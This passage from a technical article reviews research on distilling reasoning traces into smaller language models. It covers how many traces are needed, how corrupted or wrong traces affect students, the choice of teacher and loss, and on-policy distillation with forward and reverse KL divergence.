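Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on traces can fail to help very small models. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) studies models with fewer than a billion parameters. Fine-tuning on traces from large models again worked better than direct reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning did help models with suitable pretraining. After thorough fine-tuning on traces, further reinforcement learning brought no significant improvement. The paper's explanation is that such small models often lack the capacity to improve on the examples they have copied.

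Size may not be the only reason, since one of the models that Javaheri and colleagues improved in this way had just half a billion parameters. That model's teacher had only 1.5 billion, and its distillation and reinforcement learning used the same limited set of questions. The models in *MobileLLM-R1* had learned from much stronger teachers, so reinforcement learning probably had less to add.

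## Which properties of a trace the student learns from

DeepSeek trained its students on about 800,000 examples and, for reasoning problems, kept only traces that ended in a correct answer. Researchers later tested whether students need so many traces, and whether the traces have to be right, by training students on much smaller sets, on traces with wrong answers, and on traces with scrambled or unrelated steps. Wrong answers did surprisingly little harm, while scrambled steps did a lot. However, small models trained on mazes learned well even from traces that belonged to a different maze.

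### How many traces are enough

In early 2025, two groups showed that about 1,000 traces could turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write a trace for each. They dropped badly formatted examples, then every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. They filled most of the final set of 1,000 by repeatedly picking a subject area at random and then a question within it, favoring questions with long traces.

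Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 7 GPU hours and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. Fine-tuning on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU hours and gave 53.3%, which is one more problem out of 30. Fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7%, and on 1,000 chosen only for variety of subject gave 26.7%, the same as before training. But on MATH-500, the scores from all these sets were within three points of one another, so the evidence for careful selection comes largely from a few AIME problems.

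The model is better known for a score of 56.7%, which it reached with budget forcing. When the model is about to end its trace, the program blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model keeps writing. This raises the score without changing the training.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used only 817 problems, picked from tens of millions. They kept problems that strong reasoning models, including R1, often failed. For each one they gathered solutions from people and several models, removed those with wrong answers, and chose the ones with clear organization, full explanations and frequent checking. The same Qwen student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The two papers' starting scores for this model on this exam differ by ten points, so a gap of that size between papers can come from the testing procedure alone.

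Both groups explain their results by saying that the student already saw a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, so a few good examples are enough to make it use what it knows. Ye and colleagues tested this by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and architecture that saw less and poorer mathematical text in pretraining, on the same 817 examples. It reached 10.0% on AIME 2024 and about 60% on MATH-500, where the newer model reached 94.8%. A small set therefore works only if the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining.

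Smaller students seem to need more. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, describe four generations of public datasets, each used to train a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Dataset | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% | 38.8% |
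| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

Dataset size explains only part of the improvement, because the questions changed with each generation and the last generation also used a different teacher. That generation had only a fifth more examples than the one before, but the model trained on it scored almost 15 points higher on AIME 2025. Guha and colleagues trained the same base model on another collection of 1.4 million examples. That model averaged 42.1% over twelve tests, compared with 55.3% for the one trained on OpenThoughts3.

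More recent work adds little evidence for the claim that 1,000 examples are enough. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the claim and concludes that the ability is latent in the pretrained weights, but its evidence is the s1 model itself. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence from a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Training it on 512 correct traces raised its average on five mathematics tests from 6.9% to 20.4%, and adding 2,560 traces with wrong answers raised it to 26.4%. The larger mixture also meant six times as many training updates, which may explain some of the further gain. Still, this student could learn more than it had from the 512 traces, and further traces helped even though their answers were wrong.

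### Damaging the traces on purpose

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of what a trace has to contain. They took 4,618 correct mathematics traces written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model, and damaged them in different ways. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version and averaged its scores on MATH-500, AIME 2024, OlympiadBench and AMC 2023, an easier competition than AIME.

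| Training data | Average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1% | 30.0% |
| 50% of digits randomized | 64.2% | 36.7% |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0% | 30.0% |
| All digits randomized | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| All sentences with reflective keywords removed | 63.0% | 33.3% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% | 33.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% |
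| All steps deleted | 49.5% | 13.3% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% | 10.0% |
| No training | 56.7% | 16.7% |

The paper's average for the untrained model appears to be a mistake. The model's four scores average 54.2%, which is also the starting point the paper gives for another experiment. Measured from 54.2%, training on correct traces added about 12 points, and training on fully shuffled traces added about 2.

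Small differences in the table mean little. Removing 20% of the keyword sentences gave 62.3%, while removing 50% gave 65.9%, and there is no obvious reason why removing more should help. Wrong answers lowered the score by 3.2 points, but three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those points. The large drops are much more convincing, and all but one of them came from changes to the steps.

The exception is the version with all digits randomized. Li and colleagues replaced each selected digit with a random one from 0 to 9, so statements such as "1+1=3" could result. They treat the good score at 70% as evidence that students tolerate wrong content. But some of the right content survives at 70%. A digit stays untouched 30% of the time, and a random replacement happens to be correct one time in ten, so the right digit appears with probability

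$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37.$$

Each of the nine wrong digits appears with probability 0.07, which leaves 0.37 for the right one. Over thousands of traces, the right digit is therefore still the student's best guess. When every digit is random, all ten have probability 0.1 and the data contain no information about arithmetic. The student then learns to write random numbers, which would explain the drop to 2.7%. The experiment shows that students can learn from noisy content, but it doesn't show that content is unimportant.

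Removing the steps themselves does more harm, and a correct solution written for a reader evidently cannot replace them. Each training example had a trace followed by a full solution with explanations, and Li and colleagues changed the steps only in the trace. When they deleted every step, the student still had complete, correct solutions to learn from, but it scored lower than it had before training. Training on the short solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems, also lowered the score on MATH-500, from 84.8% to 70.4%.

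Students trained on shuffled steps wrote long responses in which words such as "wait" no longer served their function. More than 92% of the responses began with something like "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems wrote "Case 2" with no "Case 1". The students learned the style of the individual steps, which were sound when the teacher wrote them, but the altered traces no longer showed how one step leads to the next.

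By contrast, the student did well without words that announce a check, such as "wait." Removing the sentences that contain them can leave most of the checking in place, since a second calculation is a check even when nothing announces it. Other researchers tested reflection more directly by cutting traces after a set number of candidate answers.

Structure and content are difficult to separate in a reasoning trace, although Li and colleagues summarize their findings as "Structure, not content". The meaning of a step such as "substitute this into the second equation" depends on the steps before it, so moving it changes the content as well as the order. Their results are stronger evidence that a student needs connected steps than that the content of those steps doesn't matter.

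### Training only on wrong answers

Yu and colleagues tested correctness on a larger scale and with more students. They took 3,000 mathematics problems and had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each. Of the 48,000 solutions, 22,222 had the right answer and 25,778 a wrong one. They trained one copy of each student on the first group and another on the second. These are the averages on five mathematics tests with the usual training loss:

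| Student | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on wrong answers | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |

Across these students, and with a second loss function as well, students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the two groups differed by about a point on average. The Llama model is the main exception. Its gain was about a fifth smaller when it was trained on wrong answers with the usual loss function, though the shortfall was much smaller with the second one.

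The students did more than memorize the errors. When Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the 3,000 problems used in training, the copy trained on wrong answers solved 34.6%, up 21.5 percentage points from before training. The copy trained on right answers solved slightly more, 36.4%.

The number of distinct problems also had little effect. Yu and colleagues compared 64,000 attempts at 500 problems (128 each) with 64,000 attempts at 16,000 problems (4 each), keeping only the correct attempts. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.8% after training on either set, and the other three students also scored about the same with both.

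In a further experiment, each student trained only on problems it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts (444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base). These students improved about as much as those trained on the random 3,000 problems, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from learning new answers.

Yu and colleagues derive their Behavioral Hypothesis from these findings. They divide a trace into factual knowledge, which includes the details of the problem and the calculations, and reasoning behavior, such as splitting a problem into parts and following a derivation to the end. They argue that distillation mainly teaches the behavior, which the student applies to knowledge it already has.

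### How wrong were the wrong traces?

A wrong final answer is a poor sign that the reasoning before it is bad. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with the product

$$\frac{8}{4} \cdot \frac{12}{8} \cdot \frac{16}{12} \cdots \frac{2008}{2004}.$$

In both a correct and a wrong solution, Qwen3-4B rewrites each factor as $(n+1)/n$ and cancels nearly all the terms. The correct solution starts at $n=1$ and gets 502, while the wrong one starts at $n=2$, runs one step too far, and gets 503/2. Almost all of the wrong solution's text would still be good material for learning the method.

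Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces are "near-correct" in this way. Their finding therefore applies to isolated mistakes by a competent teacher, and may not hold when the whole line of reasoning is nonsense.

The selection of traces may also have favored the wrong traces. A teacher fails more often on hard problems, so the set of wrong traces must have contained more attempts at hard problems than the set of right ones. The wrong set was also 16% larger. If harder problems make better training data, as Ye and colleagues found, the difference in difficulty would have hidden some of the damage from the errors. Researchers could separate the effects of difficulty and errors by using an equal number of right and wrong attempts at each problem.

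The main experiments also used Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, in which it answers without a separate long trace. The solutions averaged 1,337 tokens, short by the standards of reasoning models, and contained much less trial and error. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other teachers and data:

| Source of traces | Student | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
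| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 20.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5% | 44.4% |
| Gemma3-12B-it | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 22.8% | 22.2% |
| Gemma3-12B-it | Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.5% | 38.4% |
| Science questions instead of mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.2% | 26.8% |
| Science questions instead of mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.6% | 43.7% |

Traces with wrong answers taught students almost as well as traces with right answers. Students trained on right answers scored higher in all six comparisons, but usually by less than a point. The largest gap was 2.1 points, with true reasoning traces and the larger student, and even there the wrong traces produced 92% of the gain. Errors may matter more in longer traces or for larger students, but two comparisons are too few to establish that, and the largest teacher had only 12 billion parameters.

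### What the choice of loss reveals

If students learn mainly how to proceed, the most useful tokens should be those where the teacher does something the student would not have done. Yu and colleagues tested two training losses that treat such tokens very differently. One is the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$ for a token with probability $p$. The other is the simpler $-p$, which several recent papers had recommended.

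The two are closely related. For any parameter $\theta$ of the model,

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta(-p),$$

so the usual loss pushes ten times as hard as the simpler one on a token with probability 0.1, but only slightly harder on a token with probability 0.9. The upward push on a token's score is therefore $p(1-p)$ with the simpler loss, instead of $1-p$. For the earlier example of a full stop, "Wait" and a comma, the two compare as follows:

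| Target token | Student's probability | Push with $-\log p$ | Push with $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| . | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| , | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

With $-p$, the student learns most from the full stop, which it already half expected, and "Wait" counts no more than the comma.

Yu and colleagues compared the losses on short solutions from NuminaMath (426 tokens on average), the medium-length ones from their main experiment, and long traces from Qwen3-4B's thinking mode (9,062 tokens). Each cell gives the average mathematics score with $-\log p$ and then with $-p$:

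| Student | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8% / 37.4% | 42.8% / 44.1% | 45.6% / 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3% / 43.0% | 47.5% / 48.4% | 56.1% / 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% / 33.9% | 39.2% / 39.6% | 46.4% / 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3% / 21.8% | 29.2% / 29.6% | 30.3% / 23.3% |

The $-p$ loss did far better on short solutions but far worse on long traces. Yu and colleagues explain that surprising tokens in a short solution are mostly noise, so the student benefits from a loss that gives them less weight. In a long trace, surprising tokens often mark a change of plan, and a student that does not learn them loses track of the reasoning.

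Response lengths suggest two kinds of failure. After training on long traces with $-p$, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 29,000 tokens per answer, twice as many as with $-\log p$, so it apparently hadn't learned when to stop. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote only half as much with $-p$ as with $-\log p$, so it seems to have learned little of the teacher's tendency to work at length.

The researchers used the same learning rate for both losses, although the two produce updates of different sizes, so better tuning might narrow some of the gaps. But the direction of the gap changes between short and long traces in all four students, and tuning alone is unlikely to explain that. The change fits the idea that students learn from a long trace largely through the tokens they would not have chosen.

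### Traces that belong to a different maze

The most radical claim is that a trace can help even when it is unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They used records of the A\* search algorithm as traces because natural language is too ambiguous to check mechanically.

A\* repeatedly explores the most promising cell it knows of. It ranks cells by

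$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the number of steps taken from the start and $h$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The trace lists every cell the algorithm adds to its list or finishes exploring, with its coordinates and both numbers. A program can check whether each entry follows the rules.

The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. The first model's training data contained only the correct paths, the second's paired each maze with its own trace, and the third's paired each maze with a different maze's trace, followed by the correct path for the original maze. An appendix reports the results of fine-tuning a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, in the same three ways on 50,000 mazes, with the traces in English sentences. All the training mazes in this table are of one type, with branching paths and no loops. "Corridor mazes"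 have longer passages and fewer branches, and "caves" have open spaces and loops.

| Model | Trace in training | Same type of maze | Corridor mazes | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, from scratch | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Small, from scratch | Own maze | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Small, from scratch | Different maze | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
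| Qwen3-8B-Base | Own maze | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Different maze | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

In the small models, irrelevant traces taken from other mazes worked as well as the correct ones and far better than no trace. When the models were trained on a second set of mazes that allowed loops, the irrelevant traces worked better than the correct ones, with 89.1% accuracy against 56.2% on mazes of the same type. A repeat with different random starting weights gave a similar result. When only some of the traces came from other mazes, accuracy first fell as their share increased, then recovered as that share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper that draws on these experiments, similarly suggests that the model may only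 need a consistent pattern to fit.

It is unclear why an irrelevant trace helps. Extra tokens give a model more computation, but length alone doesn't always help. In the Countdown experiments described earlier, placeholder tokens of the same length as real solutions brought no improvement. A trace may also be easier to write when it doesn't have to match the maze. Across the test mazes, about 36% of the traces from the model trained on matching traces contained a malformed entry, compared with 10% from the model trained on mismatched ones. A small model that has to carry out thousands of search steps correctly has many chances to make a mistake before it reaches the path.

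There are good reasons not to extend the finding to large reasoning models. For a model trained from scratch on mazes, a phrase like "close this cell" gets its meaning only from the maze data. A pretrained model has already been trained on a great many texts in which conclusions follow from what precedes them, and fine-tuning builds on what it learned from them. The small models also had half a million examples of a single task, while the students in *s1* and *LIMO* had about a thousand examples from many areas.

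The appendix supports this caution. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results for Qwen3-8B-Base as largely consistent with the others, and its accuracy rose from 1.3% to 98.0% with irrelevant traces. But it rose just as high with no traces. On corridor mazes, accuracy was 21 points higher with matching traces than with no traces, while irrelevant traces gave no improvement. On caves, both kinds of trace did worse than none. The pretrained model therefore gained from a trace only when the trace was about the right maze.

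Li and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When every step in a trace came from some other problem, their students' average score fell below that of the untrained model. These traces were also incoherent from one step to the next, whereas each irrelevant maze trace was a complete and valid search. The two experiments therefore don't directly contradict each other, but neither experiment suggests that a large pretrained student benefits from traces for a different problem.

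### Where the teacher and the problems mattered

Students may still learn from traces with wrong answers, but they learn more from some correct traces than from others. A week after releasing their first model, Muennighoff and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions. The student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. In a separate evaluation, DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student scored about the same, 49.6%, after training on 800 times as many examples. Traces from Claude 3.7, another strong model, worked less well than R1's.

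A grading model judged 53.6% of the original Gemini traces correct and 63.0% of the R1 traces. Correctness had little effect on Yu and colleagues' students, so this nine-point difference is unlikely to explain such a gain. Some other property of the R1 traces probably made them better training data.

A stronger model is not always a better teacher. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B taught better than R1, although it scored lower on the target benchmarks. Its traces may have suited the student better, and other researchers have since tried adapting traces to the student. Across their more than 1,000 experiments, Guha and colleagues also tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, but none improved results significantly.

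The choice of problems made a clearer difference. Guha and colleagues built sets of 31,600 examples from dozens of sources, always with R1 as the teacher. Students trained on the best mathematics source averaged 58.8% on the mathematics tests, and those trained on a weak one averaged 38.6%. Using the best one or two sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen. Yu and colleagues found that 500 problems do as well as 16,000, but all of their problems came from one collection, so the two findings are compatible and suggest that the kind of problem matters more than the number.

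Difficulty is probably part of what makes a source of problems good. Ye and colleagues had R1 solve 500 easy problems from MATH and 500 from past AIME exams, then trained a student on each set of solutions. The student trained on the AIME set scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than the one trained on the easy set. Old AIME problems resemble new ones, which may explain some of the gain, but the same student also did best on MATH-500, at 91.2%.

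Ye and colleagues also sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality. The student trained on the best level scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 and 12 points higher on MATH-500 than the student trained on the worst. This is the strongest evidence that the quality of a trace matters when the problem stays the same. But the levels reflect how well a solution was organized, explained and checked, and the better solutions also taught the student to write longer responses. The comparison supports the view that students learn from the way a solution proceeds, but it provides little evidence about the effect of correctness.

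### What the results add up to

Most of these findings fit the idea that a pretrained student learns from text in which each step follows from the problem and earlier steps, and that damage to a trace matters to the extent that it breaks those links. The slip in the product problem changes one starting value, but the later steps still follow from it. Shuffling breaks a link at nearly every step, and randomizing all digits breaks one at every calculation.

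On this reading, the final answer is a weak measure of how useful a trace is, which would explain why filtering by answer helped Guha and colleagues so little. Developers still have reason to check answers, because correct traces were usually slightly better and checking against a known answer takes almost no effort. On hard problems, though, correct attempts are rare, and DeepSeek's rule of keeping only correct solutions removes every trace for a problem the teacher never solves. Some of those traces would probably have made good training data.

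The evidence does not support the stronger claim that meaning is irrelevant. It comes mostly from mathematics, with students of at most 32 billion parameters that had already learned a good deal of the subject in pretraining. In nearly all the "wrong" traces, most of the reasoning was probably sound. A decisive test would need traces that read smoothly and refer back to earlier steps correctly, but whose steps are invalid throughout. If students learned as much from those traces as from sound ones, the appearance of reasoning would be enough.

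## Fitting traces to the student, and working without the teacher's trace

Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces has two weaknesses, even when every trace is sound. The traces may be too long or too unfamiliar for the student to learn from. The student also never practices recovering from its own mistakes, because it trains only on text the teacher wrote. Researchers have responded by rewriting traces to suit the student, and by having the student write the text while a teacher scores it. In other cases there is no trace to copy, because the training data contains only answers or the teacher's developer hides the traces.

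### Long traces and small students

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 problems from MATH. One version of the data had long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. The other had short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size that does not write long traces. These are the students' averages on five mathematics tests:

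| Student | Short solutions | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 58.2% |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and all five larger ones did better with long traces. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much on their own, but the pattern is consistent. Yu and colleagues' results, described earlier, show the same reversal between students of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

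Teacher size had a similar effect. Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 20.4% after learning from a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 16.9% after learning from a 72-billion-parameter one. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 6.6 points higher with the larger teacher.

Small models can sometimes learn from long traces. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did, but it had over a hundred times as many examples and started from a model specialized in mathematics. Li, Yue and colleagues found that long traces are much less of a disadvantage for small models with that specialization than for general ones. They suspect that small general models know too little mathematics to follow a strong teacher.

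Their remedy was to mix one long trace with every four short solutions. Qwen2.5-3B then averaged 45.9%, compared with 43.4% when trained on short solutions alone. However, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites research in which even a small amount of long-trace data made small students sharply worse, so the right share of long traces probably depends on the student and the data.

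### Rebuilding traces for one student

A more elaborate approach starts from the student's own attempts. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, call their method REDIST. They designed it for questions that come with supporting documents and require several linked facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was from. It has four steps:

1. The student writes four attempts at each question. A program picks one, preferring attempts with the right answer.
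2. A second model writes four edited versions. If the attempt was right, this model removes unsupported claims and spells out missing links. If it was wrong, the model also sees the correct answer and repairs the reasoning.
3. A frozen copy of the original student reads each version along with the question and documents. The program keeps the versions from which this copy reaches the right answer, then chooses the one that makes that answer most probable.
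4. The student trains on the chosen traces, with some extra weight on the tokens of the answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on questions from one collection, MuSiQue, and tested it on that collection and two others. The scores are the share of answers that match the correct one exactly:

| Training data | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
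| The student's own correct traces | 42.6% | 52.1% | 51.2% |
| The student's attempts, selected as in step 3 | 55.2% | 57.7% | 55.0% |
| New traces, written without the student's draft | 55.4% | 48.3% | 57.0% |
| REDIST | 58.4% | 68.6% | 63.3% |

Training on answers alone raised the student's scores on MuSiQue but slightly lowered them on the other two collections. Training on traces helped the student with new kinds of questions, provided the traces were good enough.

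The comparison with newly written traces is the best test of whether familiarity matters. The second model had the same documents and access to correct answers, but it did not see the student's draft. When trained on these new traces, the student scored 20 points lower on 2Wiki, but only 3 and 6 points lower on the other two collections. With 1,000 test questions per collection, the sampling error in each score is about 1.5 points, so it is unlikely to explain the 2Wiki gap.

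With Qwen3-4B, a simpler way of selecting traces scored half a point higher than REDIST on 2Wiki. All the tasks supplied the evidence needed for the answer, so it is unclear whether REDIST would help with long mathematical traces, where the student may have no usable draft to repair.

### Answering from part of a trace

Students that copy long traces also copy their unnecessary length. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, leave the traces as they are and train the student to need less of them. The teacher, a frozen copy of the student, writes a full trace and an answer. The student sees only the beginning of that trace, cut at a random point, and learns to give each token of the answer the same probability as the teacher did after the full trace. The loss excludes the trace tokens.

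After this training on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 63.5% with 128 reasoning tokens and from 54.7% to 86.3% with 256. At the full limit of 8,192 tokens, accuracy on these easy problems fell only slightly, from 94.5% to 93.6%.

Accuracy fell more on harder problems. Training on Dolci Math lowered the same model's full-length accuracy on that dataset from 34.2% to 24.2%. This is likely because the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answer, right or wrong, and the teacher was wrong about two thirds of the time on these problems. The student may have learned to settle early on a wrong answer that a longer trace would sometimes have corrected. However, a version trained on GSM8K improved to 39.3% on Dolci Math while losing five points on MATH-500. Anyone who uses the method therefore has to check full-length accuracy separately.

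### How on-policy distillation works

None of these changes to the traces lets the student practice continuing from its own mistakes. Suppose that, on average, one in every 1,000 tokens a student writes is one its teacher would never write. The chance that a 5,000-token trace contains no such token is $0.999^{5000}$, which is less than 1%. After such a token, the student is continuing a text unlike any in its training data, so further mistakes become more likely.

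On-policy distillation deals with this by training on text the student writes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which the American AI company published in October 2025, describes the procedure:

1. The student writes an attempt at a problem, as in reinforcement learning.
2. The teacher reads the attempt. At each position, it computes the probability it would have given to the token the student chose.
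3. A program subtracts the student's log-probability for that token from the teacher's. The result is the token's reward.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more probable and tokens with a negative reward less probable. The student then writes new attempts.

For token $y_t$ after the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, the reward is

$$r_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

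This method gives each token its own score, whereas reinforcement learning with GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same credit. It needs neither a correct answer nor a finished attempt. The teacher can score the whole text in a single pass, which takes much less compute than generating it.

In one example, the student is asked how many ice cubes remain whole in a hot frying pan. It treats the question as arithmetic and gets a wrong number. The tokens that begin the misleading phrases receive the largest penalties. The wrong answer at the end receives almost no penalty, because it follows predictably from the text before it.

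### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The procedure reduces a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It depends on which set comes first. Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices and reverse KL over the student's:

$$\text{forward} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

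where $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ the student's. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms,

$$\text{forward} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37,$$

$$\text{reverse} = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51.$$

Reverse KL is the average penalty in the procedure above. If the student draws the teacher's preferred token, the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.59. If it draws the other token, the reward is −1.61. Each happens half the time, so the average reward is −0.51, and the reverse KL is 0.51.

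Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text reduces forward KL, since the cross-entropy loss is forward KL plus an amount that depends only on the teacher. The two measures can rank students very differently:

| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (same as the teacher) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

The last two students are equally far from the teacher by forward KL, though one uses the rarer token too often and the other almost never uses it. Reverse KL penalizes the latter much less, because that student almost always picks tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. A student trained with reverse KL therefore tends to concentrate on the teacher's main method and can drop the alternatives. Training with forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher does, including methods the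 student can't complete.

Reverse KL can't teach the student a token it never writes, because only tokens in the student's own text receive a score. Thinking Machines Lab therefore fine-tunes the student on example traces first, then refines it on-policy.

### Results and costs

The Qwen3 technical report, Alibaba's 2025 account of its models, compared the method with reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the figures:

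| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's output | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores with a tenth of the computing time. As with DeepSeek's distillation, only a developer that already has a good teacher model can get this saving.

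The company then ran its own test on Qwen3-8B-Base. Fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with traces from QwQ-32B brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, covering some 77,000 prompts, raised this to 70%. Progress with ordinary fine-tuning had slowed, and the company estimated that it would take about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation needed about 9 times less computation if the traces already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher had to generate them. Nobody ran that longer training, so both ratios depend on the earlier trend continuing.

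The company had planned to use Qwen3-32B as the teacher but switched to Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Qwen3-8B is a finished model of the same size and family as the student, so this result fits the evidence that students learn better from familiar text.

Training can raise a student's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the variety of its solutions. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the student's pass@1 rose from 4.2% to 12.0%, but its pass@1024 fell from 70.0% to 53.3%. The base model overtook the trained one somewhere between 32 and 64 attempts. The teacher's pass@1024 was 76.7%, so the student lost solutions that the teacher could still find. Such a loss would be expected from reverse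 KL, though it was smaller on AIME 2025 and absent on AIME 2026.

The method can also make the student worse. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026), the standard version made Google's Gemma4-E4B-it substantially worse at mathematics, code and science. That model had already been trained to follow instructions and reason well, so it had more ability to lose than a weaker model would.

### What open models use it for

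In 2026, developers of open models began to use on-policy distillation mainly to combine several models into one. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview of published reports, explains that when a model learns mathematics, code and other skills one after another by reinforcement learning, each stage tends to weaken the earlier ones. Developers can instead train a separate specialist for each subject and have one student learn from all of them. The specialists are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model.

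DeepSeek (2026) released its V4 models, which it trained this way, on April 24, 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialist teachers and a loss that adds up the student's divergence from each:

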